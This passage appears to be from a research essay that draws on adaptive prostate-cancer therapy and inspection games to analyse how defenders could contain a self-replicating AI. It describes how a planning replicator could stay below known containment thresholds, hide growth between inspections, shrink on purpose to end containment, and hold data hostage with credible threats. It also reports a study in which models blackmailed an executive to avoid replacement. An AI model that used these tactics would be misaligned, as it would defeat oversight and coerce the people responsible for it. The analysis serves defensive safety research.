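A defender could try something similar by planting altered copies among a replicator's own and protecting them from the defender's other measures until they had taken over most of the machines. Since there would be no bait to refuse, the original copies would have to recognise the planted ones and stop them from spreading. Tumour cells can't do this, but a replicator might, for example by checking each new copy's weights against its own.

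## Containment thresholds that the adversary can predict

A defender that can't destroy a population has to decide how large to let it grow before acting and how far it must shrink before stopping. Many defenders fix both levels in advance. The best-known example in cancer treatment is a small trial of adaptive therapy for prostate cancer. Its rule is simple enough that any opponent with a memory could learn it.

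### The abiraterone trial

The drug abiraterone keeps a tumour from making its own testosterone. Doctors usually give it every day until the cancer progresses. Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues (2017), in *Integrating evolutionary dynamics into treatment of metastatic castrate-resistant prostate cancer*, describe a trial at the Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida that timed doses by PSA, a blood marker of prostate cancer. Each man stopped taking abiraterone when his PSA had fallen to half its pre-treatment level, and resumed when it had risen back to the full pre-treatment level. One cycle took from three months to more than a year. Scans showed progression in only one of the first 11 men, compared with 14 of 16 men who took the drug continuously.

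Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution-based mathematical models significantly prolong response to abiraterone in metastatic castrate-resistant prostate cancer*, give the longer-term results:

| | Adaptive therapy | Continuous treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 17 | 16 |
| Median time to progression on scans | 33.5 months | 14.3 months |
| Median survival | 58.5 months | 31.3 months |
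| Men still in treatment without progression | 4 | 0 |

Salvioli and colleagues describe the same trial, with slightly different figures. The men on adaptive therapy also spent 46 per cent of their time off the drug.

The comparison is weak because nobody assigned the men to treatments at random. The 16 men on continuous treatment had either declined to join the trial or started treatment before it opened. Mistry (2021), in *On the reporting and analysis of a cancer evolutionary adaptive dosing trial*, objected that the 2017 report gave no information about these men, or about blood measurements that predict how well abiraterone will work. The report also compared its patients with 546 men from an earlier trial. But the Moffitt trial admitted only men whose PSA had already halved on abiraterone, while the earlier trial included men who might not respond at all. Mistry concluded that patients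 should stay on continuous treatment until a randomised trial showed otherwise.

*Response to Mistry* (2021) conceded that both groups were "imperfect controls". It included figures showing that the two Moffitt groups had similar PSA levels, tumour grades and sites of spread, but the researchers had not routinely checked one of the blood measurements Mistry named. They had planned a randomised trial, but doctors then began giving abiraterone earlier in the disease.

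The way the trial counted progression may also have favoured adaptive therapy. A man whose scans showed progression during a pause went back on abiraterone and could stay in the trial if the drug worked. Men on continuous treatment had no pauses, so they had no such second chance. This could have lengthened the time to progression in the adaptive group, but it would not explain the difference in survival.

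The randomised trial ANZadapt is testing the pause-and-restart approach against continuous treatment. Its registry entry, *Comparing treatment strategies for advanced prostate cancer*, gives a target of 168 men in Australia and the Netherlands. ANZUP's *ANZadapt* page lists the trial as in follow-up and gives no results. In *Mathematical Biomarkers of Adaptive Therapy Outcomes in Prostate Cancer*, Gallagher, Strobl and colleagues (2026) found that PSA readings from the first cycle largely predicted how long adaptive abiraterone would work in 13 men. All 13 were on adaptive therapy, so this doesn't show whether they did better than they would have on continuous treatment.

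Other trials use a much lower stopping level. UroToday's *De-escalation of ADT and AR Pathway Inhibitors in mHSPC* (2026) reports on 75 men who stopped all treatment after 18 to 24 months, once their PSA was below 0.2. Eighteen months later, 41 per cent were still off treatment and had recovered their testosterone. Stopping this late is not adaptive therapy. An older trial, which paused treatment only after eight months and only if PSA was below 4, did no better than continuous treatment. Zhang and colleagues' simulations suggest that by the time of the pause, too few sensitive cells were left to hold back the resistant ones.

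### Why a fixed rule is safe against cells

The rule affects the cells only by determining whether the drug is present. If a mutant cell made less PSA, the doctor would stop treatment slightly sooner. But the pause would help the mutant's drug-sensitive neighbours as much as the mutant, so selection would not favour the mutant. The doctor can publish the rule and use it unchanged on the next patient, as with an evolutionary trap.

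PSA can still mislead the doctor by accident. Zhang and colleagues assume that all the cancer cells make about the same amount of PSA. If resistant cells made less, the tumour would be larger than it seemed, so the trial also required scans every 12 weeks.

Tumours also grow slowly enough for monthly checks. Zhang and colleagues estimated from the PSA readings that sensitive cells increase by 1.56 per cent a day, doubling in about 44 days. A tumour just below the level at which treatment restarts would be only about 60 per cent larger a month later.

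In the researchers' simulations, restarting the drug late did little harm compared with stopping it late, which did a lot. Some men stayed on abiraterone for weeks or months after their PSA had halved because their doctors were waiting for scans to confirm the response. The extra treatment killed too many of the sensitive cells. In the simulations, stopping after a 20 per cent fall in PSA worked better than stopping after a 50 per cent fall, and waiting for an 80 per cent fall worked worse. Zhang and colleagues chose 50 per cent as a compromise because stopping earlier would have required more tests and clinic visits.

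### What a planner could do with the same rule

Suppose a defender starts containment measures against an AI replicator when an inspection finds 1,000 visible copies and stops them when only 500 are left.

A replicator that knows the rule can stay at 990 copies. A population that didn't know it, and that grew to 1,000, shrank to 500 and grew again at steady percentage rates, would average about 720. The replicator that knows the rule therefore permanently keeps over a third more copies, but the defender never has to use its measures and the population never reaches 1,000. This may be acceptable if the copies only use up some computing power, but not if 990 copies are enough to do serious harm.

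Research on industrial control systems describes a similar limit. Software in a plant compares sensor readings with the values that a model of the process predicts, and raises an alarm when the difference exceeds a set level. An intruder who knows the level can disturb the process while keeping the difference slightly below it. The alarm then limits how much damage the intruder can do unnoticed in a given time, but small amounts of damage can add up. A lower alarm level allows less unnoticed damage but causes more false alarms.

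The rule for stopping gives the replicator another opportunity. Once the measures start, it can shut down 500 of its own copies, wait for the defender to stop, and grow back to 990 in about five days if it doubles every five. It would choose to lose the copies that matter least, whereas the defender's measures might have removed the most useful ones. The decline is real, but it doesn't show that the measures worked. (A replicator might also falsify the count, which is a different problem.)

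Changes that would improve the rule against a tumour could therefore make it worse against a replicator that can plan. If the defender stopped after a fall of 20 per cent, the replicator would need to give up only 200 copies and could replace them in less than two days. Waiting for a second measurement harmed some of the cancer patients, but it would be a sensible precaution here.

### Growing between inspections

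Inspections give a planner something else to predict. Suppose that they come every 30 days, and that the population doubles every 5 days, in line with Zhou and Freeman's estimate that a replicator on household devices would double in a matter of days. A replicator with 990 copies just after one inspection can double six times before the next, reaching

990 × 2⁶ = 63,360 copies.

If the replicator shuts down all but 990 of its copies the day before each monthly inspection, the defender's records will show a stable population.

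Foresight accounts for only part of this overshoot. A population that doubled blindly could have anywhere from 1,000 to 64,000 copies when an inspection first found it over the limit. If the outbreak was equally likely to begin on any day, the average would be about 15,000. Infrequent inspections alone therefore let a population reach an average of about 15 times the trigger, and planning multiplies that by about four. The planner's greater advantage is that it can repeat the overshoot next month because, unlike the blind population, it has not been detected.

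The defender can make inspections unpredictable without inspecting more often. If each day carries a 1-in-30 chance of an inspection, a 30-day run of growth goes unseen with probability (29/30)³⁰, or 36 per cent. Three such runs in a row go unseen only 5 per cent of the time. The replicator also can no longer predict when to shut down its extra copies.

Random inspections have a serious drawback against a population that grows this fast. With fixed inspections, someone looks at every run within 30 days. With random ones, 13 per cent of runs would go unseen for 60 days, long enough for 990 copies to become four million if the replicator had enough machines. The population grows faster than its chance of staying hidden falls, so in this model its expected size at discovery is infinite unless the daily chance of inspection is more than 1 − 2^(−1/5), or about 13 per cent, which means an inspection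 about every eight days on average.

A defender can limit this risk by choosing inspection dates at random while capping the time between them. *Timely inspection and deterrence* uses the term "critical time" for the longest period within which an inspector must detect a violation. If the defender could cope with at most 8,000 copies, the critical time for a population starting at 990 would be about 15 days. More frequent inspections also help, even if the dates are public. Inspecting every five days instead of every 30 takes six times as many inspections, but the population can only double between them rather than grow 64-fold.

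### What inspectors gain by being unpredictable

Researchers have studied this problem since the early 1960s, when they began applying game theory to arms control. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) analyses a facility that may start a violation at any time during a year. A thorough inspection at the end of the year is certain to find any violation, and the inspector can make one extra visit before then. The longer a violation goes undetected, the more the facility gains.

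If the facility can see the extra visit, the inspector should come in the middle of the year. With error-free inspections, Avenhaus's formulas then give an average of six months before detection. Choosing the date at random doesn't improve this, because the facility can wait for the visit and start its violation straight afterwards. If the facility can't tell when the visit has happened, the inspector should pick a random date in roughly the first seven and a half months, which reduces the average time to detection to 4.4 months.

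When an inspector has only one visit to make, a facility that sees it knows there won't be another. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) studies inspectors with a limited number of visits and an opponent who counts them. The smallest case has two periods and one visit. The opponent gains 1 from an undetected violation and loses 1 from a detected one. The inspector should visit in the first period with probability 1/3. A violation in the first period then brings an average gain of 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. Waiting brings the same average gain, because with probability 1/3 the inspector has already used the visit and the opponent can violate in the second period without being detected.

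Von Stengel found that, under certain assumptions about the payoffs, the best inspection schedule doesn't depend on how many violations have already gone undetected. This helps a defender who can't know how much hidden growth has occurred. If the inspector can commit to the random schedule, the opponent does best to obey the rules as long as any inspections remain.

Inspecting with a 1-in-30 chance each day avoids a dwindling supply of inspections, since one inspection gives no information about when the next will come. But the defender has to accept an irregular workload. The average is about 12 inspections a year, but 8 or 16 would not be unusual. A defender that stopped after 12 would give the replicator the rest of the year to grow.

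Evaders can also detect an inspection before it begins. In the simplest ticket-checking model, Avenhaus shows that a transport company should check passengers with a probability equal to the fare divided by the fine. Munich's checking rate was close to this, yet in 1997 its inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus suggests this was partly because regular fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before they could start checking. A replicator that noticed preparations for an inspection could escape in the same way.

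### An alarm level for an opponent who knows it

Inspectors also have to decide how suspicious a reading must be before they act. If chance were the only concern, they could set the alarm at a level that readings under normal conditions rarely exceed. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, pointed out that an inspected party might make detection less likely by tampering with whatever the inspector samples. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995), in *Inspection Games*, therefore treat the inspector's statistical test as part of a game against the inspected party.

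In one of the models that Avenhaus describes, an inspected party gains d from an undetected violation and loses b from a detected one. Leaving aside the harm that false alarms do to it, the party will obey the rules if the probability that the inspector misses a violation is below

b/(b + d).

Suppose a replicator has 700 copies and is considering whether to expand to 950. The defender estimates the number of copies from network traffic, with random errors whose standard deviation is 100. Detection would lower the replicator's utility by 1 unit.

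| How the defender sets the alarm | Alarm level | False alarms per inspection | Chance of missing the expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| To have one false alarm in 100 inspections | 933 | 1% | 43% |
| To deter a replicator that would gain 4 | 866 | 5% | 20% |
| To deter a replicator that would gain 9 | 822 | 11% | 10% |

The errors in the estimate are the same in every row. The threshold has to fall because the replicator has more to gain, which the statistician's method does not account for. With an 11 per cent chance of a false alarm at each inspection, a defender that inspected every month would average more than one false alarm a year. If the replicator cared about expanding far more than it feared detection, no practical threshold would deter it.

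The defender should announce the level to deter the replicator from expanding. As in the earlier inspection game, the defender also has to be bound to keep inspecting. Avenhaus shows that if the inspector is free to skip inspections, and inspections can raise false alarms, the other side will sometimes break the rules.

An opponent who knows the alarm level can also divide a violation into smaller ones. Suppose a nuclear plant checks its stock of material each month, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 1 kg. The alarm goes off if more than 3 kg seems to be missing in any month, and false alarms occur in about 1.6 per cent of years. A thief who takes 1 kg every month has only a 24 per cent chance of setting it off during the year. If the inspectors instead add up the monthly differences over the year and set the alarm at about 7.4 kg, which gives the same rate of false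 alarms, they have a 91 per cent chance of detecting the thief.

The thief gains nothing against the yearly total by dividing up the theft, because the missing amount is 12 kg either way. The disadvantage is that the thief may have all the material before the inspectors add up the figures. A defender facing an AI replicator could add up small signs of growth in the same way, but would have to do so over days rather than a year.

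### Hiding the threshold

A defender might keep the trigger secret so that the replicator can't stay just below it. Suppose that the defender draws a new trigger before each inspection, with every level between 500 and 1,000 equally likely, and removes the entire population if it is above the trigger. A replicator with x copies, for x in that range, survives with probability (1,000 − x)/500. The number it can expect to keep is

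x(1,000 − x)/500.

This is largest at x = 500, so the replicator does best to stay at half the size that a public trigger of 1,000 would allow. At 990, it would expect to keep only about 20 copies.

A public trigger of 500 would hold the replicator to about the same size as the hidden trigger would, but it would cause more false alarms. If an innocent burst of activity pushed the count to 600, the public trigger would always go off, while the hidden one would go off only one time in five.

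The benefit depends on how severe the measures are. If the replicator loses only half its copies when it exceeds the trigger, as under the stopping rule in the abiraterone trial, its best size rises to 750, and it sets off the measures half the time. The defender also has to keep drawing new trigger levels, because a replicator could discover a secret but fixed one by growing slowly until the defender reacted, perhaps in a part of the network it could do without.

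Keeping the threshold secret makes it harder for the public to hold the defender to account. If the threshold is public, anyone who can see the count can tell whether the defender acted when it should have, and a company whose machines the defender shut down can challenge the decision. A defender that kept the threshold secret could miss an outbreak and then claim that the count never reached it. To guard against this, the defender could give each threshold to an auditor in advance and publish it after the inspection, though the public would still learn of a mistake only afterwards.

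Random inspection dates involve less secrecy, because the defender can publish the odds and conceal only the dates. People may still dislike not knowing when measures will start. Wu, Strobl and Scott (2026) note in *Adaptive therapy and its challenges* that patients may feel uneasy about pauses in treatment and about not knowing when it will resume, even though the rule is not secret.

### Using several measurements

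A defender can also detect more expansions by combining alarms, without lowering any single alarm level. The alarm in the first row of the table misses 43 per cent of expansions. Three such alarms based on independent measurements, such as network traffic, electricity use and checks of stored files, together miss only 8 per cent, and at least one gives a false alarm in 3 per cent of inspections. A single alarm that missed as few expansions would give false alarms in about 14 per cent of inspections.

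This calculation assumes that the errors are independent, which is easier to achieve when they happen by chance than when an adversary plans them. Three alarms that get their data from the same monitoring software could all fail together if the replicator understood that software. Alarms that measure different things are harder to evade. Cancer researchers also want more varied measurements, but to learn more about the tumour. Wu and colleagues hope that tumour DNA in the blood will show doctors which kinds of cell a tumour contains as well as how large it is.

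Using several measurements can also make it harder for a replicator to get containment lifted by deliberately shrinking. The defender could start containment when any one measurement sets off an alarm and stop only when all of them have fallen. Containment would then often run longer than necessary. Overtreating a tumour is dangerous because it can kill the drug-sensitive cells that compete with resistant ones. A replicator that manages its own reserve of quiet copies has no such rivalry for the defender to preserve, so the main drawbacks of longer containment would be expense and disruption to the people who use the network.

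## How a replicator could take the lead through commitments and threats

The replicators in the inspection examples knew the defender's rule and planned their growth around it. This made them difficult opponents, but the defender still led. A replicator that could bind itself to a policy might reverse the roles, and the defender would then have to find its best response to that policy.

Suppose a company finds a replicator on machines that also hold its customer records. The company can purge, wiping every machine the copies may have reached and rescuing the records as it goes, or it can tolerate the copies. The replicator can yield by retreating to a few unimportant machines, or hold out by staying on all the machines it occupies and destroying the records if a purge begins. The game is invented, and each cell lists the company's payoff first.

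| | Replicator yields | Replicator holds out |
|---|---|---|
| Defender purges | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Defender tolerates | 3, 2 | 1, 4 |

A replicator that yields to a purge still gets a payoff of 1, because a few copies escape. Each side wants to hold firm while the other yields, but both do worst if neither yields. Game theorists call this Chicken, after two drivers who speed towards each other until one swerves.

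If neither side can commit, the game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one side is stubborn and the other gives way, but nothing in the game determines which side does which. In the third, both choose at random, with the company purging two-thirds of the time and the replicator holding out half the time. A third of the time, the company purges while the replicator holds out, which destroys both the records and the copies.

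| Who has made a commitment | What follows | Defender | Replicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the defender, to purging | The replicator yields | 4 | 1 |
| Neither | Both choose at random | 2 | 1.33 |
| Only the replicator, to holding out | The defender tolerates it | 1 | 4 |
| Both | The purge destroys records and copies | 0 | 0 |

### Leading without moving first

The economist Thomas Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagined a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000. The seller knows this and can hold out for nearly that much. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Any higher price would now leave him worse off than not buying. The buyer gains by giving up the option to pay more, because the seller must now accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

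Schelling (1980) calls the power to commit oneself "equivalent to 'first move'" in games like this. The order in which the players physically act matters much less. Even if a replicator has been in the company's network for weeks before anyone notices, the company leads if its insurer requires it to wipe infected machines and the replicator has read the contract. The company might also choose when to purge the copies and still be the follower, because they had already rigged the records to be destroyed.

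The insurer's penalty for tolerating the replicator must exceed 1, because if the replicator holds out, the company gets 1 by tolerating it and 0 by purging it. With a smaller penalty, the company would still back down and would pay the penalty as well.

### Why a doctor need not be believed

A doctor leading a tumour needs no such contract, because the cells in the models of Stein and colleagues adapt only to doses they have already received. In the earlier example of dose and resistance, the Stackelberg doctor needed only self-discipline to keep the dose at 1/3. If the cells had to set their resistance in advance and could reason about the doctor, they would see that at a resistance of 1/3 the doctor would want to give 2/3, so they would prepare for a higher dose. Their resistance equals the dose the doctor would choose in response only at 1/2, which is the Nash equilibrium. The doctor's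 result then falls by a quarter, from 0.167 to 0.125, even if the doctor sincerely meant to keep to the lower dose.

The doctor could recover that quarter by proving that the dose would stay at 1/3. A defender therefore needs credibility against a planner, but not against a tumour, and needs it even before the planner has made any threat.

Threats also require an opponent that can understand them. A doctor can't use threats to keep cells sensitive to treatment, and the cells can't deter the doctor by threatening to spread. When a replicator can plan, both it and the defender can use threats.

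### What a threat needs

A threat is a commitment to harm the other player if it takes a certain action. Schelling distinguishes it from a warning, in which a player only says what it would want to do anyway. A replicator that says it will look for new passwords if the company changes the old ones is giving a warning. If it says it will destroy the records if the company begins a purge, it is making a threat. The company has reason to doubt this threat, because once a purge has begun, the replicator gets 1 by yielding and 0 by destroying the records.

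That doubt goes away only if the replicator can do the harm after the company has acted, the company knows about the threat before it acts, and the replicator cannot back out.

The replicator's ability to carry out a threat depends largely on speed. If the company can cut the power to every machine at once, no copy will be running to destroy anything. The replicator would need a trigger that was outside the company's reach or that worked faster than the purge.

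The company's engineers may not believe the replicator's threat if it shows them no evidence, but showing them exactly how it has rigged the records would also show them what to disarm. The replicator could destroy a small part of the records to prove that it can do the harm, but this wouldn't prove that it would do so when yielding was the better choice for it.

The greatest difficulty for an intelligent replicator is closing off its own retreat. Conficker was certain to follow its code because it could do nothing else, whereas copies that can rewrite their plans can also abandon them. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, lists three ways of making a commitment credible, and a replicator could try each:

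- It could reduce its own freedom of action by handing the trigger to a simple program with no off switch. The company would still have to be convinced that no hidden switch existed.
- It could change its future payoffs by staking its reputation. If it faced many companies, backing down once would encourage the others to purge.
- It could create a risk that it did not fully control, for example by letting each copy decide at random whether to destroy its share of the records.

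A replicator also has to make a promise believable, because a company that expects to lose its records anyway has no reason not to purge. Suppose the replicator binds itself to hold out if the company purges and to yield if it doesn't. The company then gets 0 if it purges and 3 if it tolerates the copies, so it tolerates them, and the replicator gets 2. An unconditional commitment to hold out would give the replicator 4 and the company only 1. Schelling points out that a threat is worth making only if it does better than simply taking the lead, so a replicator that could make either commitment would have no use for the conditional one in this game.

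An adversary with nothing to lose needs no commitment to make its threats credible. The replicator's payoff of 1 for yielding to a purge assumes that some copies escape. If the purge would eliminate every copy, the replicator would get 0 whether or not it yielded, so it would lose nothing by destroying the records. Schelling observes that a government cannot get spies to give themselves up merely by threatening to hunt them; it must also promise immunity to those who come forward. A defender that wants a replicator to give up its hostages may likewise have to promise credibly to leave it something it values. Doctors can aim for a complete cure without this concern because cells do not retaliate when treatment would eliminate them.

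A replicator may also have more copies than a defender can remove at once. Schelling describes a robber with six bullets holding up twenty men. Together they could overpower him, but if he announces that he will shoot whoever moves first, none of them may want to start. The defender could likewise threaten to remove whichever copy attacked first. This would work on copies that each cared about their own survival. If the copies cared only about a shared goal, enough of them to use up the defender's capacity could attack first, and the rest could follow.

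### Commitments that the other side misses

Schelling also considers two people bargaining by letter. Each can make a final offer that becomes binding when signed, and neither knows what the other has signed until the post arrives. If both sign incompatible offers, they lose a deal that both wanted.

A commitment can also stop working if the other side sees it imperfectly. In the earlier inspection game, a defender that visibly committed to inspecting every time would get 2, because the replicator would stay small. Suppose instead that the replicator relies on a report of the defender's choice that is wrong one time in a hundred. If the replicator were sure that the defender always inspected, it would treat any report to the contrary as a mistake and stay small. The defender could then get 3 by not inspecting, so always inspecting can't be part of an equilibrium. In the only equilibrium without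 random choices, the defender never inspects, the replicator spreads fast, and each gets 1.

The economist Kyle Bagwell proved a general version of this in *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995). If any action could produce any report, however rarely, the equilibria without random choices lead to the same outcomes as if both sides had moved at once. Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens later showed that random choices can restore most of the advantage. In the inspection game, the defender can inspect 99 per cent of the time, while the replicator always stays small after a report of an inspection and stays small about half the time after a report of no inspection, which gives the defender an average payoff of 1.99. Small errors therefore need not lower the defender's payoff much, but the two sides might still settle on the worse equilibrium.

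In the purge game, an unseen commitment can be disastrous. Suppose each side must decide whether to commit before it can learn what the other has done. If only one commits, the other finds out in time and gives way. If neither does, they choose at random as before. Let r be the chance that the replicator commits. The company gets

4(1 − r) by committing, and r + 2(1 − r) by waiting,

so it should commit whenever r is below 2/3. By the same reasoning, the replicator should commit whenever the company's chance of doing so is below 8/11. If each gives the other an even chance, both commit and both get 0.

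The company and the replicator can do badly even if they judge each other correctly. In the equilibrium where both sides are unsure, the company commits with probability 8/11 and the replicator with probability 2/3, so both commit and collide almost half the time. The company's average payoff is 1.33 and the replicator's is 1.09. Both would do better if neither could commit.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that advanced AI systems could race one another to make commitments. An agent that judges actions only by their consequences will threaten others when it expects them to give in, and will itself give in to a credible threat. Each such agent therefore wants to commit before the other does, and so before it has thought carefully about what to commit to. In his example, two AI systems each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them, but they differ slightly on which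 demands are fair and which are bullying. When they meet years later, their commitments lock them into a war.

The outcome of a race to commit first depends on the order in which the agents learn about each other, not on clock time. An agent that studies its opponent first may discover a commitment that it then has to accommodate. Schelling similarly points out that nobody can deter a bargainer by committing first if no message can reach him. A replicator's ability to model the defender could therefore work against it if it discovers that the defender will certainly purge.

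Kokotajlo considers the objection that such capable systems would see the danger and avoid it. He replies that they would be under pressure to commit early, when they may not yet be wise enough to do it well. Another objection is that people rarely make ruinous threats. He answers that an AI system could make itself vengeful by altering its own code, which people can't do, and might be harder to retaliate against. He says he holds his claims weakly.

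*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed that an agent could escape another agent's influence by making its own commitment before simulating the other. Within days, the post's author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The author still thinks the proposal might keep two slightly incompatible commitments from escalating into disaster. That would be useful, but the race would still take place.

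The argument is weaker for the company and the replicator than for two AI systems that can inspect each other's code. A company makes its commitments slowly, through laws, contracts and published procedures. A replicator can easily read these commitments, which favours the company if it made them before an outbreak.

### Slow players and fast ones

A player can take the lead without making any promise, by changing its behaviour more slowly than its opponent. Suppose many companies and many replicators play the purge game, and each group gradually shifts towards whichever choice has been working better. Companies do better by purging when fewer than half of the replicators hold out, and replicators do better by holding out when fewer than two-thirds of the companies purge.

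If nearly everyone starts out stubborn, both groups begin to soften. If the replicators soften faster, the share of them holding out drops below half while most companies are still purging. Purging is then the better choice for companies, so they stay stubborn and the replicators keep yielding. If the companies soften faster, the replicators win in the same way. When nearly everyone starts out accommodating, both groups harden, and the faster one wins because it becomes stubborn first.

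Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003), in *The Red King Effect*, modeled species that benefit from each other and found that the slower-evolving species was likely to get the larger share of the benefits. Biologists had expected the faster one to come out ahead, as it does in the arms race between hosts and parasites, which they call the Red Queen effect. The Max Planck Society's *Evolving slower gets you the bigger piece of the pie* (2003) explains that each species grows best where it is selfish and its partner is generous. Most individuals therefore come from selfish populations, and when two selfish populations meet, the faster-evolving one gives way. Lachmann compares this to the advantage of having one's hands tied in a negotiation.

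*The Red Queen and King in finite populations* (Veller, Hayward and colleagues, 2017) showed that the effect is less general than it first seemed. When one side's gain was the other's loss, evolving faster always helped in the long run. In games with shared interests, whether it helped depended on the payoffs, on what made one side faster and on how long the game lasted. In the version closest to the purge game, a population under weaker natural selection did better at first but worse over a very long period, as rare mutations moved the populations from one equilibrium to another. A longer generation time helped at first but made no difference in the long run.

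Learning systems show a similar reversal. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) examines organisations that use a model to judge people who adapt to it. Those people can become the leaders if the organisation updates its model much faster than they adapt, whereas earlier work had assumed that the organisation leads. Suppose an email company retrains its spam filter every few hours, while spammers change their methods once a week. By the time the spammers can judge a new method, the filter has already adjusted to it. As leaders, they do best by choosing the method that will draw the most favourable response from the filter.

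Zrnic and colleagues proved that the slower side ends up leading if the speeds differ enough, if the faster side has time to settle on its best response, and if the slower side learns well from experience. They cite ride-hailing drivers who logged off together so that the pricing software would detect a shortage and raise fares, then logged back on. The drivers could steer the software because it reacted almost at once.

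Being steered does not always harm a defender. In games of pure conflict, a player never does worse by responding than by leading. Zrnic and colleagues also found cases in which both sides preferred the organisation to follow. In one, a model predicts an outcome from people's characteristics, which they can change by up to two units to get a more favourable prediction. If the true relationship has a strength of 1, an organisation that leads has an extra prediction loss of 0.4, and the people gain 0.4. When the people lead, they change their characteristics by only one unit, because they know that a larger change would make the model rely on those characteristics less. The organisation's extra loss then falls to 0.25, and the people's gain rises to 0.5.

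A defender that recalculates its best response every hour could become the follower of a replicator that changes its methods once a week. The defender can act quickly and still lead if it follows a fixed policy, such as wiping any infected machine within seconds, whatever the replicator does next. If it instead decides each time whether wiping is worthwhile, the replicator can steer its decisions, however fast it makes them.

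A replicator can copy itself quickly without revising its policy quickly, so rapid growth doesn't make it a follower. A defender benefits from being slow only if it can survive until the replicator gives way. Waiting carries no penalty in the purge game, but in a real outbreak the replicator population would be growing while the defender waited.

### Threats by AI systems

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, a model announced an intended action and then privately chose its actual one, so it could bluff. Each model reasoned explicitly about commitment in most of its games, from 62 per cent for GPT-5.2 to 85 per cent for Claude. Payne asked the models to assess each other's credibility on every turn, which encouraged this reasoning.

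The models' threats seldom worked. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of the 268 moves at the nuclear level, which ranged from alerts to strikes. The few successes came from models that had already shown they would follow through. No model in any game chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender. When two copies of Claude played each other, each found the other highly credible, but both still held out. They reached nuclear use by the fourth turn, and the game ended on the seventh.

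GPT-5.2's results illustrate the risk of judging a replicator by its record. In games with no deadline, it was restrained and lost all four it played against other models. In games with a deadline, it escalated sharply and won six out of eight. Opponents that had learned to expect restraint did not anticipate the escalation. A replicator that had always yielded might similarly stop yielding once it knew the date of a purge.

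These games tested reputation more than commitment, because a model was always free to go back on what it announced. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial. Each model had a character to play and a contest to win, which could explain some of the stubbornness.

In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a model in charge of a fictional company's email learned that an executive was about to replace it and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs, and leading models from other companies often did the same. Anthropic had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement. It has since reported that newer Claude models rarely or never blackmail anyone in this test, though they may also have learned to recognise the test. The threat was weaker than it looked, because the model could not reveal the affair once it had been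 switched off. To make the threat credible, it would have had to schedule an email revealing the affair and give up the power to cancel it.

Both studies show that models will make threats in some circumstances. Neither study showed a model removing its own ability to back down, convincing its target that it had done so, and winning a concession as a result. Both also involved single models, so they don't show whether a population of copies could keep to one threat.

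### Replies open to the defender

A defender can weaken a threat by removing what the replicator holds hostage. Suppose the company has backups from which it could recover most of its records, so that the company gets 2 instead of 0 from purging a replicator that holds out. Purging is then better for the company than tolerating, whether the replicator yields or holds out. The replicator would get 0 by committing to hold out, so it does better to yield. The backups need not be perfect, since any payoff above 1 has the same effect. Some hostages, such as patients who depend on a hospital's equipment, have no backup, and the defender would have to put them out of a replicator's reach in advance.

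Schelling thinks the best defence against a threat is to act before the other side makes it, because the threat then has nothing left to deter. For the company, this would mean purging the copies as soon as it found them, before they had rigged the records. This advice conflicts with adaptive therapy, where a doctor gains by holding back, and with any plan to study a replicator by watching it for a while.

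Delegation lets a defender commit itself without relying on willpower. Schelling gives the example of police officers who carry numbered traffic tickets they can't erase. An officer who writes down the licence number before speaking to the driver can no longer be talked or frightened out of issuing the ticket. Time locks protect bank managers in the same way. A company could authorise an outside firm to wipe infected machines and make sure its own staff could not stop the process.

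The replicator might then try to make a deal with the outside firm, just as the seller in Schelling's house example could offer the third person in the bet a small sum to release the buyer. The firm therefore has to be hard to reach or have its own reasons to refuse, such as other clients who depend on its firmness. Delegation is also dangerous if the replicator has already bound itself, because both sides then get 0. The company should make the arrangement public before any outbreak, so that a replicator learns of it before deciding whether to commit.

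Refusing to reward threats helps the company mainly in later encounters. Suppose it expects to meet two replicators, one after the other, that both plan to commit to holding out. If it gives in to both, it gets 1 + 1 = 2. If it purges the first, it gets 0 from that encounter, but there is some chance z that the second, having seen this, yields instead of committing, which gives the company 4. Otherwise the company gives in to the second and gets 1. Purging the first therefore gives the company 1 + 3z on average, which is more than 2 if z is more than one-third.

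When there are many separate companies, the one that refuses to give in loses its records, while the others benefit from its example. Each would therefore prefer that another company refuse. A law against giving in could solve this, as could a fund that compensated companies for the losses. The fund would also make refusal more credible, because the replicator could see that the company had less to fear.

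A policy of refusing threats works only on a replicator that takes the policy into account. A simple worm would destroy the records whether or not anyone had ever given in to a threat, but a replicator that can anticipate a refusal has a reason not to make a threat that will fail. For the same reason, ignoring messages helps only if the defender starts before the replicator sets its trigger. Schelling remarks that a kidnapper can't expect a ransom if he can't contact the family. But a company that cuts off communication after the trigger is set may just not hear about the threat.

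The defender can also look for a way around a commitment the replicator has already made. Schelling suggests finding an interpretation of the commitment under which the other side is not bound to act. If the trigger destroys the records when someone wipes a machine, the company might first copy them out slowly, or freeze the machines without wiping them. A simpler trigger is more likely to miss such moves. A replicator that can update its trigger could close these gaps, but it could also switch the trigger off, so the company would have less reason to believe the threat.

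## How a replicator could mislead the defender about its own state

Whether a company should purge a replicator, tolerate it or bargain with it depends on the company's beliefs about how many copies there are, what they can do, what they want and what would remove them. The company learns much of this by watching how the copies respond to its measures. A doctor learns about a tumour in the same way, but a replicator, unlike a tumour, could deliberately respond in ways that mislead.

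### Reading a tumour from its responses

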